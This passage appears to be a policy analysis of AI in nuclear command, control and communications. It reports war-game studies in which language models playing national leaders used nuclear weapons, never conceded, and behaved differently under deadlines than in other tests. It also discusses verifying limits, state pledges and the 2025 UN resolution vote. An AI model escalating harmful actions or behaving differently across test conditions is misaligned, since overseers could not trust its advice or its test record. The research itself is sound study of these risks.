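Several researchers have tested what language models choose when they play national leaders or advise them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most widely discussed experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

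On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had committed. A random rule sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

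At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, a strike on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
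| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose one of the three full-scale wars in the last column. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower level, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it used them in 17% of games and lost every time to the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the games. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently in another. This matters for nuclear advice because every decision to launch on warning has a deadline.

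No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats also rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design on a much larger scale. Researchers from CSIS and the data company Scale AI gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios with fixed answers to choose from. They varied the country and some of the wording and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses. Threats were more common, and the share of responses with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

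The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. It is hard to see how a leader could rely on an adviser that switches between nuclear and non-nuclear options when asked the same question again. Responses also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all the models, nuclear options made up 31% of responses for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

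The gap between 95% and less than 2% is smaller than it looks, because the studies count different things. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from escalation building up over a long game, and from differences in scenarios and models.

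Five older models showed a similar pattern in a 2024 war game. All of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a policy brief on the study. The worst of the five was the only one not trained on human feedback, a standard method for making models follow instructions safely. Payne's models all had this training and still escalated, so it does not seem to be enough to prevent escalation.

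### What can policymakers learn from these games?

Critics object that war games exist to study people. Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in nuclear war gaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a game between language models produces data about language models and reveals little about how human leaders would act. They also think the models' training data makes escalation the expected result. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that are absent from the training data.

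This argument counts strongly against using such games to predict wars between human leaders, but less against using them to judge AI advisers, because a government then needs to know how language models behave. If models escalate because of their training data, an adviser built on the same models may do so too, unless its developers correct for it.

The rules of Payne's game are a more serious problem for that purpose. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding anything therefore did little to help a model win. Real leaders would also face the deaths of their citizens and the ruin of their cities, which the game represented only as losses of military strength. No model ever conceded, but that may be due as much to the scoring as to the models. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

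The study by Jensen and colleagues avoids some of these problems but has others. The models could not ask for more information or consult an ally, and the researchers had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time.

A more detailed setup may also produce calmer results. For RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay supplied an AI model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then ran scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use occurred mostly when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay's exercises with human players produced similar results, which gives the finding some support, though he designed both the exercises and the simulations. Even limited use would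 be the first nuclear attack since 1945.

The conditions in these experiments are far from those in real nuclear forces. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A military adviser built on a language model would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, so it might do better or worse than the public versions. The games can't be used to estimate the probability of a nuclear war, but they give good reason not to trust a model's advice in a crisis after only a few reassuring tests.

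### Could AI make nuclear decisions safer?

The best argument for AI in early warning is that leaders already have too little time. If software could cut a five-minute check to one minute, a president facing a 30-minute missile flight would gain four minutes to ask questions. Su and colleagues accept that faster processing could give leaders more time to respond. AI could also compare a new alarm with every earlier false alarm and alert the officer if it looks like sunlight on cloud. This would have helped Petrov only if the designers had already seen that error, but it could prevent the same mistake from happening again.

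The risk depends on how a military uses the software. A program that can only cast doubt on an alarm can't cause a false one, although it might wrongly dismiss a real attack. A program that raises alarms by itself adds a new source of error. The false-alarm calculation suggests that an independent check is far more useful than a moderate improvement to the existing detector, so AI would help most as a separate check that uses data from a different sensor.

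Peacetime planning is probably the safest place to start using AI. Keay argues that nuclear strategy is based on a few historical crises, and that simulations could reveal dangerous routes to escalation before anyone takes them. Analysts would have months to find errors in the results, but the simulations would help only if analysts remembered that the crises in them were invented.

Even Perimeter can be defended on similar grounds. Hoffman says it was meant to take pressure off ageing Soviet leaders. A leader who believes retaliation will happen anyway has less need to launch on an uncertain alarm, and can wait to see whether any warheads land. Podvig likewise considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal and essential part of a nuclear force. The automation reduces the risk of acting on a false warning but adds the risk that the system itself will fail.

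Whether faster software gives leaders more time to decide depends on their plans. A state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating can use the extra minutes to check the warning, while one that plans to launch on warning can also use them to launch sooner or start deliberating later. Where a missile arrives within 45 seconds, as in Pakistan's case, no software can give a leader enough time to think. Kimball recommends that nuclear-armed states move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time even if the AI never works as its supporters hope.

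## Could a limit on AI in nuclear systems be defined and verified?

Governments could write a one-sentence ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, though such a ban may not need much checking. A broader rule would have to cover the software that shapes what leaders believe about an attack, because that software poses most of the danger. States have not agreed on what that rule would include, and no known method could verify compliance inside another country's command system.

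### Four possible rules

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects several ways that nuclear-armed states have described human control. The table matches the states' wording to four possible rules, from narrowest to broadest.

| Rule | Closest official wording |
|---|---|
| No AI launch decisions | Biden and Xi, 2024: "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
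| Human approval of every launch | US law for the 2025 fiscal year: "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| Human control of everything that informs the decision | United States, Britain and France, 2022: human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| No AI in NC3 at all | None |

A ban on AI making launch decisions would prohibit almost nothing that is publicly known to exist. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds no serious proposal to let a computer make that decision. The ban could also miss older automation, such as Russia's Perimeter system, if it defined AI narrowly. Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), for example, uses "AI" only for systems trained on large datasets, which excludes those that follow fixed rules. A state could also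 obey the ban formally while leaving its leader dependent on software. Lin imagines a chain of command with no people in it, where software processes the sensor data and gives a confident recommendation to the leader, who still makes the decision but knows only what the software has reported.

A rule that people must approve every launch would apply to any machine, with or without AI, so it would cover Perimeter too. It would forbid fully automatic retaliation, but it might not cover what a weapon does after launch. An officer could approve the launch of a nuclear-armed underwater drone like Russia's Poseidon, which might then choose its own target. Su and colleagues believe that no autonomous nuclear weapon is in operation yet, and suggest an international ban while that is still true. Approval can also mean very little, since a leader might give it days in advance or an officer might confirm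 whatever appears on the screen. The "positive human actions" in the American law could be a missile crew turning its keys. Requiring this stops software from launching a missile by itself, but it doesn't stop a crew from carrying out an order based on a false alarm.

Requiring human control of everything that informs the decision would cover the early-warning and planning software that worries experts most. It would forbid a warning system from reporting an attack to the president before an officer had checked it. But it is hard to decide which systems the requirement should cover. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many other sensors and networks feed into nuclear decisions. An analyst who uses a language model to summarise reports on a conventional war could affect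 what a president hears about a nuclear one, and the president might never know. Limiting the promise to "critical" actions narrows it, but each state decides for itself which actions are critical. In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, the United States left out "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, which one person somewhere in the process could satisfy.

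A ban on all AI in NC3 would be the broadest limit, but its scope would depend on how "AI" is defined. According to the European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), nuclear-weapon states already use older, rule-based AI in these systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches. If the ban covered these tools, states would have to dismantle equipment they rely on. If it covered only machine learning, it would still forbid harmless uses such as software that predicts when a missile part will fail.

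A state could get around this ban by, for example, having an intelligence agency run the model and send only its conclusions to the nuclear command. The line between nuclear and conventional systems is also becoming harder to draw. The United States is replacing analogue NC3 equipment with digital systems, and has to fit them into a wider project to connect the sensors and forces of all its services, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026). States also define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition covers much more infrastructure.

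### What would real control require?

A stronger rule would specify what the person in the loop needs to challenge the machine's output. States in the talks on autonomous weapons have listed some of these needs, including enough information about the system and its surroundings, room for judgement, and the ability to interrupt the system. A nuclear version could require that anyone who assesses an attack has at least one source of information that the AI model has not processed, time to consult it, and authority to reject the model's output. Lin's automated chain would not meet this requirement, but Petrov would have met it in 1983 because he could compare the satellite alarm with the ground radars.

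Governments would still argue about how much time is enough, and some reject this approach altogether. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. That is a fair criticism of the existing wording, but Russia was just as vague in its own report to the 2026 NPT conference, where it said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Negotiators could define these terms if governments wanted them to, so the lack of a definition is a smaller obstacle than having no way to check compliance.

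### Why is software harder to check than missiles?

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn AI experts not to confuse the two main forms of nuclear verification. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. In the second, rivals check each other's forces under arms control treaties. These checks can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. A limit on AI in NC3 would need checks between rivals.

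These checks work because weapons are physical objects. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, and inspectors can count launchers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that trained experts can independently confirm such measurements against objective standards. Building a missile force takes years, so inspectors have time to detect it even if inspections are slow.

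An AI model is a file that technicians can copy, store on another computer while inspectors visit, and reinstall overnight. Lin argues that inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code it is running, and that a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. With machine learning, seeing the code may not be enough, because the system's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values that people can't read as rules. Researchers are trying to translate these values into something people can understand, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, their methods can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

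Inspectors could test a model on sample data and record a digital fingerprint of the file. This would show how that version behaved in the test, but not whether officers use the same version in a crisis or whether a second model runs in another bunker.

Inspectors would also need access to NC3 systems, which Mennesson and Harjani describe as isolated and opaque by design. They say nuclear-weapon states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details. This reluctance is reasonable, because an inspector who learned which images confuse a country's warning software could tell their own military how to hide a launch, and a diagram of the communications network would show an enemy which links to cut. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), see a similar trade-off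 as the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection, and for NC3 there may be no level of access that does both.

The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reports a concern among non-nuclear states that rivals become more suspicious of each other because AI in NC3 is hard to check. A government that can't see what its rival has installed may assume the worst and automate more of its own system.

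Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". This is convincing for rules about software inside a command centre, but less convincing for rules about the weapons that carry the software, because other states could observe a nuclear-armed naval drone and its home port. The difficulty of verification also matters more when a state is more strongly tempted to cheat.

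### How likely must detection be?

A simple model shows how these factors interact. Suppose a state that cheats without being caught gains g, a state that is caught loses c, and the chance of detection is p. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pc. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

p > g / (g + c).

Suppose a state gains 1 unit from a violation if it isn't caught. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting the violation, as they might with a field of new missile silos, the loss from being caught only has to exceed about 0.11 units to deter it. If they have a 2% chance, which may be too high for a program in a secret bunker, the loss has to exceed 49 units. These percentages are invented, but the difference in scale would be similar for any rule that is easy to check in one case and nearly impossible to check in the other.

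It is hard to think of a penalty 49 times as large as the benefit. The most likely response to a violation is that the rival installs similar software. If that leaves the cheater worse off by about as much as it had hoped to gain, the chance of detection has to be above 50% to deter cheating. Several weak detection methods can help if they work independently. Three methods with a 5% chance each would together catch about 14% of violations, which lowers the required penalty from 49 times the benefit to about 6 times.

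Weak inspections also do little to reassure a rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating, and an inspection finds nothing. If the inspection had a 90% chance of catching a violation, the government should lower its estimate to about 4%. If it had a 2% chance, the estimate should fall only to 29.6%, so an honest state would gain almost nothing by opening its bunker to inspectors.

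The model leaves out some difficulties. Detection does not always lead to a penalty, because a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to reveal the evidence. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as cheating, which would be doubtful under a rule about everything that "informs" a decision.

### Do states need to be stopped from automating a launch?

The model's result is much more hopeful when a state gains little from cheating. If the gain falls from 1 to 0.01, a 2% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating once the penalty exceeds 0.49. If a state would rather keep the decision in human hands anyway, its gain from cheating is zero or negative, so the rule needs no inspectors.

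There are good reasons to think most leaders are in this position. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to give up important decisions. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. The technology's risks and limited military value are another reason for caution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation highly risky and warns that autonomous nuclear weapons would have trouble identifying objects reliably or navigating without satellites.

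But these reasons may not last. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not yet fully studied the technology. Better AI would weaken that objection.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that an automated launch system could make nuclear threats more believable, since a leader who has given up some control can't easily back down. This gives states a reason to automate, which is a serious objection to relying on self-restraint. It is a weaker reason to worry about secret cheating, because the threat works only if the enemy knows about the system, so the state would have to reveal its own violation.

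Secrecy makes more sense for a state that fears an attack on its leaders and wants to be sure of retaliation. The Soviet Union had this fear and built Perimeter without announcing it. A country with a small arsenal, whose leaders an enemy missile could reach in a few minutes, might make the same choice. Self-interest is therefore a better guarantee for states that expect their forces and leaders to survive a first strike.

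A narrow ban would still have some use. Perry World House notes that governments have readily disavowed launches by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing them. A binding promise would make it harder for a future leader to abandon the policy quietly, and would give officers grounds to object. It would do little about bad advice from software, because a leader who keeps the launch decision may still want the fastest possible warning system. Cheating on a rule about warning software could bring large gains and would be no easier to detect.

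### Does recent work on AI verification help?

Recent technical proposals are more promising for large AI projects than for NC3. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) argued that preparation could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear treaties had already managed, but it dealt mainly with AI development on thousands of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) worked out six methods for such projects: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure variables such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

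The first three depend on scale. Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months and so need large data centres and a lot of electricity. A program that screens satellite images for missile launches could probably run on a few servers. Chip monitoring might reveal that a state had trained a very large model, but not that it had copied a small one into a warning centre. The hardware methods also need more research before they can resist a determined cheat, and no government is likely to let a rival attach devices to its nuclear command computers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. That may work for a commercial data centre, but secrecy would also obstruct an inspection of an NC3 bunker.

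The methods based on people could apply to NC3 because they don't require access to the machines. Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available methods, but say their effectiveness is unclear. They would probably be weaker in NC3 than in a company, because few people know how the whole system works and someone who reported a violation to a foreign government could be charged with treason. Interviews with nuclear officers would also need their government's consent. National intelligence is therefore the most realistic check, but other states may not believe what one government's spies report.

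### What could states do without full verification?

Su and colleagues propose a series of smaller steps, and other experts have added more. The table shows which steps could apply to NC3 and what an outsider could check.

| Measure | Could it apply to NC3? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Yes | The text, but not the practice |
| Hotlines and notice of incidents | Yes | Reports of incidents that others also noticed |
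| Shared testing standards | Yes, if each state tests its own systems | The standard, and any results a state releases |
| Domestic audits | Yes, by people with security clearance | Only that an audit took place |
| Limits on autonomous nuclear weapons | To the weapons, not the command network | Vehicles, bases and tests, but not all software |
| Slower launch postures | Indirectly | Some physical steps, such as storing warheads away from missiles |

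Publishing doctrine is the easiest step. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly asks nuclear-weapon states to inform relevant forums about their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", and the resolution has no verification clause. A state could therefore comply without revealing anything an enemy could use. Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse a declaration to reinforce these national statements. Published doctrine would be more useful if states specified whether human control covers early warning, because other governments would then have a specific claim to question.

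Hotlines could limit the damage when a military AI system fails. If a warning program raised a false alarm and a country began to move its forces, its officers could quickly explain the movement to a rival. Su and colleagues think a hotline for AI-related incidents would be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. But a government would have to admit a flaw in its system when it felt most exposed, so it would probably report only the incidents it could not hide.

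Rules about behaviour avoid the need to inspect software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. Su and colleagues suggest using that agreement as a model for AI-enabled systems. A similar agreement could require underwater drones to keep a minimum distance from submarines that carry nuclear missiles. If a drone came too close, a navy could object without knowing what code the drone ran, although it might have to reveal its submarine's location.

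Shared testing standards could address errors inside NC3. Perry World House argues that an agreement could refer to commercial testing practices more easily than to classified programmes because they are already partly public, and that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for rules written now to stay relevant for years. States could agree on a set of past failures that every warning system must handle. Lin describes one from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic tape contains all the data expected in an attack, so an AI that combined only sensor data would almost certainly have treated it as a real attack. Each country could run this test in private. It would have no proof that others had done the same, but would still have reason to run it, because a false alarm endangers the country that receives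 it.

The same self-interest makes domestic controls more practical than foreign inspections. Kimball recommends independent audits, regular reports on AI tools in nuclear operations, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. An auditor with security clearance could examine code that a state would not show foreign inspectors. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Leaders could order this disclosure without a treaty, and they would then know where a recommendation came from. These domestic controls would not reassure a rival who doubted the auditor's independence.

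Limits on weapons and launch postures are easier for outsiders to observe, but states would have to give up more. Su and colleagues say a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, since a state could otherwise call its weapon conventional. Such a ban could affect drones that armed forces want for conventional war. Storing warheads away from missiles would make a hasty launch much harder, whatever software a country used, but a state that fears a surprise attack would see that difficulty as a reason to refuse.

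Panda and McKeon say politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, but they still want experts to start technical work before governments are ready for an agreement. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare verification methods. A similar exercise for AI could use a mock warning program trained on invented data. Each side could hide a forbidden function in the program and see whether the other side's inspectors found it, without having to reveal anything about its real command system.

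## Why do nuclear-armed states promise human control but not support a UN resolution demanding it?

Nuclear-armed states can choose the wording of their own promises and change it later, while a UN resolution gives other governments a say in both. This difference explains their lack of support for a resolution better than most of the objections they raised in 2025, when the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems. Some of those objections were fair, but other governments had similar complaints and still voted for the resolution. Five of its nuclear-armed opponents also voted against putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

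### What has each state promised?

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in 2022, committing to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China made a narrower one with the United States that November, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has described its practice in general terms without promising to keep to it.

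When India explained in November 2025 why it had abstained on the UN resolution, its delegate said that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). A few days earlier, Pakistan had warned the First Committee that AI weapons without "meaningful human control" increase nuclear risks. Pakistan was commenting on other countries' weapons as much as its own, and it made no promise about its nuclear command.

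| State | Public statements | What people would control | Legal weight | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint statement, 2022, repeated in October 2025; joint statement with China, November 2024; law for the 2025 fiscal year; report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing a decision on nuclear use; the law covers only execution | Political promises, plus a domestic law that Congress can change | Against |
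| United Kingdom | Joint statement, 2022, repeated in October 2025 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision | Political promise | Against |
| France | Same as the United Kingdom | Same as the United Kingdom | Political promise | Against |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Abstained |
| India | Statement to the First Committee, November 2025 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statement of position | Abstained |
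| Russia | Remarks by the commander of its missile forces, December 2024; report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Undefined: human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Description of practice | Against |
| Pakistan | Statement to the First Committee, October 2025 | Undefined: a warning about AI weapons in general | None | Abstained |
| Israel | No known promise | – | – | Against |
| North Korea | No known promise | – | – | Against |

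Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on who controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers would follow standing orders, but the law does not require anyone to make a new decision.

None of these statements is binding under international law. The American statute has the most force at home, since it requires "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. But it does not apply to the warning software that could shape those decisions, and no other government can enforce it. The other American promises are easier to change, and the government needed nobody's consent to shorten its "human in the loop" pledge in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference.

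### What does the resolution say?

Mexico began consultations on a draft resolution in July 2025 and brought it to the First Committee in October. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. It has nine introductory paragraphs, which give the reasons for it, and four operative ones.

The resolution's introductory paragraphs list some of the dangers researchers have described, including shorter decision times, misleading outputs and bias. They also note the American-Chinese statement and the French and British policy, and urge other states to make "similar explicit declarations". So the Assembly was asking for much the same thing as Dean had eighteen months earlier. One paragraph mentions possible benefits of AI, but only for nuclear disarmament, such as help with verification.

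The main demand, in paragraph 1, is that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. The word "including" means that the demand also applies to systems without AI, so it would cover older automation such as Russia's Perimeter. The paragraph names no particular states, so it applies to all nine that have nuclear weapons.

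Paragraph 2 urges "nuclear-weapon States" to adopt and publish policies on human control of any NC3 system that contains AI. Under these policies, the systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges these states to carry out the policies and voluntarily tell relevant forums how they do so. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Read that way, the paragraph does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

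Paragraph 3 stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing forums. Paragraph 4 places the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The resolution does not define AI or human control, set a deadline for publishing a policy, or specify which tasks in NC3 a person must perform. It covers command systems but not what a weapon does after launch. Switzerland, which voted in favour, told the committee that the text did not address the particular problems of human control over nuclear weapons and was not concrete enough about follow-up work.

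These gaps exist partly because Mexico was trying to win support. Egypt praised the consultations but regretted that the text had become much less ambitious, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states still "elected to turn their back".

### Who voted for it?

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The official record, the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), dates the vote to 31 October. Klare gives 6 November, which is also his date for the resolution on military AI in general. The official date is almost certainly right, because France, Britain and the United States explained their votes on 31 October, after the committee had voted.

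The final vote was 118 to nine, again with 44 abstentions, according to UN General Assembly records. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The committee vote closely followed military alliances. All 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France abstained, making up about two-thirds of the abstentions. Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection, abstained too. Australia voted in favour despite relying on the same protection.

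Results from the same session, as listed by Reaching Critical Will, show how much the nuclear subject reduced support.

| Resolution, final vote in the General Assembly, 2025 | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | 119 | 45 | 12 |

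Almost 50 fewer countries supported the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems than the one on military AI in general. Nearly the same number supported the resolution on the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. This suggests that many governments voted according to their general position on nuclear weapons, although the supporters were not exactly the same. Switzerland, for example, backed the nuclear AI resolution but abstained on the treaty resolution. The two votes differed mainly in their opposition. Japan and Pakistan, for instance, voted against the treaty resolution but only abstained on the nuclear AI one, which suggests that they found it harder to oppose human control outright.

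### Does the resolution neglect AI's benefits?

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of Britain and the United States, gives one reason for opposing the resolution: it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. Its next sentence repeats the three countries' promise to keep human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions.

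Critics have a point when they object that the resolution neglects AI's benefits. It mentions only benefits for disarmament, and omits the possibility that software might recognise a false alarm or give a leader more time to decide. Switzerland, Australia and Japan also wanted more on AI's benefits. India said that states should not stigmatise a whole technology and that AI might improve nuclear command, control and communications.

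The complaint is a better reason to amend the text than to oppose it. Switzerland and Australia shared the concern but voted in favour, and Japan abstained. The demand in paragraph 1 would let any state use AI to check for false alarms, as long as people stayed in control. India's worry about stigma applies more to the introduction than to the demand, because the introduction calls AI's technical limitations "inherent". States could oppose that introductory paragraph separately, and eight did, including South Korea, which then abstained on the resolution as a whole. Pakistan voted for the paragraph but abstained on the whole text.

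### Is it too early to demand human control?

Russia gave a much fuller explanation on 30 October, the day before the committee voted. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called such initiatives "clearly premature" because states have no shared understanding of AI or of human control. The delegate argued that any commitment would therefore be speculative and open to many interpretations. India also said some of the concepts needed more discussion.

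The resolution does have a weakness, because governments could interpret "human control" differently. One could count an officer who passes on every warning as human control, while another could insist on an independent check.

But vague wording also makes a resolution easier to support, since each state can choose the reading that suits it. The United States and China made their joint statement without waiting for a definition. Paragraph 3 calls for the common understandings that Russia says are missing. Russia voted against paragraph 4, which would bring the subject back for more discussion a year later. That vote is hard to reconcile with the view that states need to discuss the concepts first, unless Russia wants the discussion somewhere else.

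### Who should discuss nuclear command systems?

Russia's delegate said the discussion should take place elsewhere, "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons" and as part of wider talks on strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first. This is a serious argument because AI in a warning system matters more if a country also fears missile defences or precise conventional weapons, and a government may refuse to limit its software unless a rival limits those defences and weapons. Only the states that run these systems can change them, as Australia acknowledged when it told the committee that nuclear-weapon states are "ultimately responsible" for managing the risks.

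Countries without nuclear weapons also have an interest, because they would suffer from a nuclear war that started by mistake. The resolution would not have stopped nuclear-armed states from negotiating among themselves. Mexico said the resolution created no new process or mechanism and cost nothing, and the text supports this. The forum objection would be much stronger against a proposal for a new UN body to inspect or regulate NC3.

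The United States made a different objection to UN involvement. It voted against the resolution on military AI in general during the same session, and said that attempting to determine AI's future at the UN "would be a gross violation of national sovereignty" (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). On nuclear weapons, its delegate told the committee that disarmament did not lack "conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control.

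France and Britain did not join the United States in voting against the general resolution. They could accept a UN discussion of military AI, but not this resolution on its nuclear uses. They seem to have objected to the nuclear subject itself, since hostility to UN work on AI can't be the main explanation for their position.

### Would compliance reveal secrets?

Russia's delegate also called nuclear command an "extremely sensitive" matter. It is, but that has little bearing on the Assembly's request, because each government could decide what to disclose about its safeguards.

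The difficulty would come later, because paragraph 2 asks states to "operationalize" their policies as well as announce them, and a government that described its procedures in detail might help an attacker. If it published how long an officer has to review a warning, for example, an enemy could plan an attack that left too little time. Governments may also fear that vague answers one year would lead to more precise questions the next. The resolution allows them not to answer, but refusing would still be embarrassing.

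### Does the link to disarmament explain the votes?

Three of the resolution's four operative paragraphs contain the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The introduction calls elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use and adds that reducing risks is no substitute for disarmament. States that rely on nuclear deterrence might reasonably see this language as an attack on their policy, even though the resolution is about AI.

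None of the five states that explained their votes on the AI resolution, the United States, Britain, France, Russia and India, cited disarmament language as a reason. The three Western states said in their joint explanation that they share the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The United States had also accepted a reference to that goal in the 2024 Seoul summit text, in the paragraph that stressed human control. Disarmament language alone therefore did not make agreement impossible.

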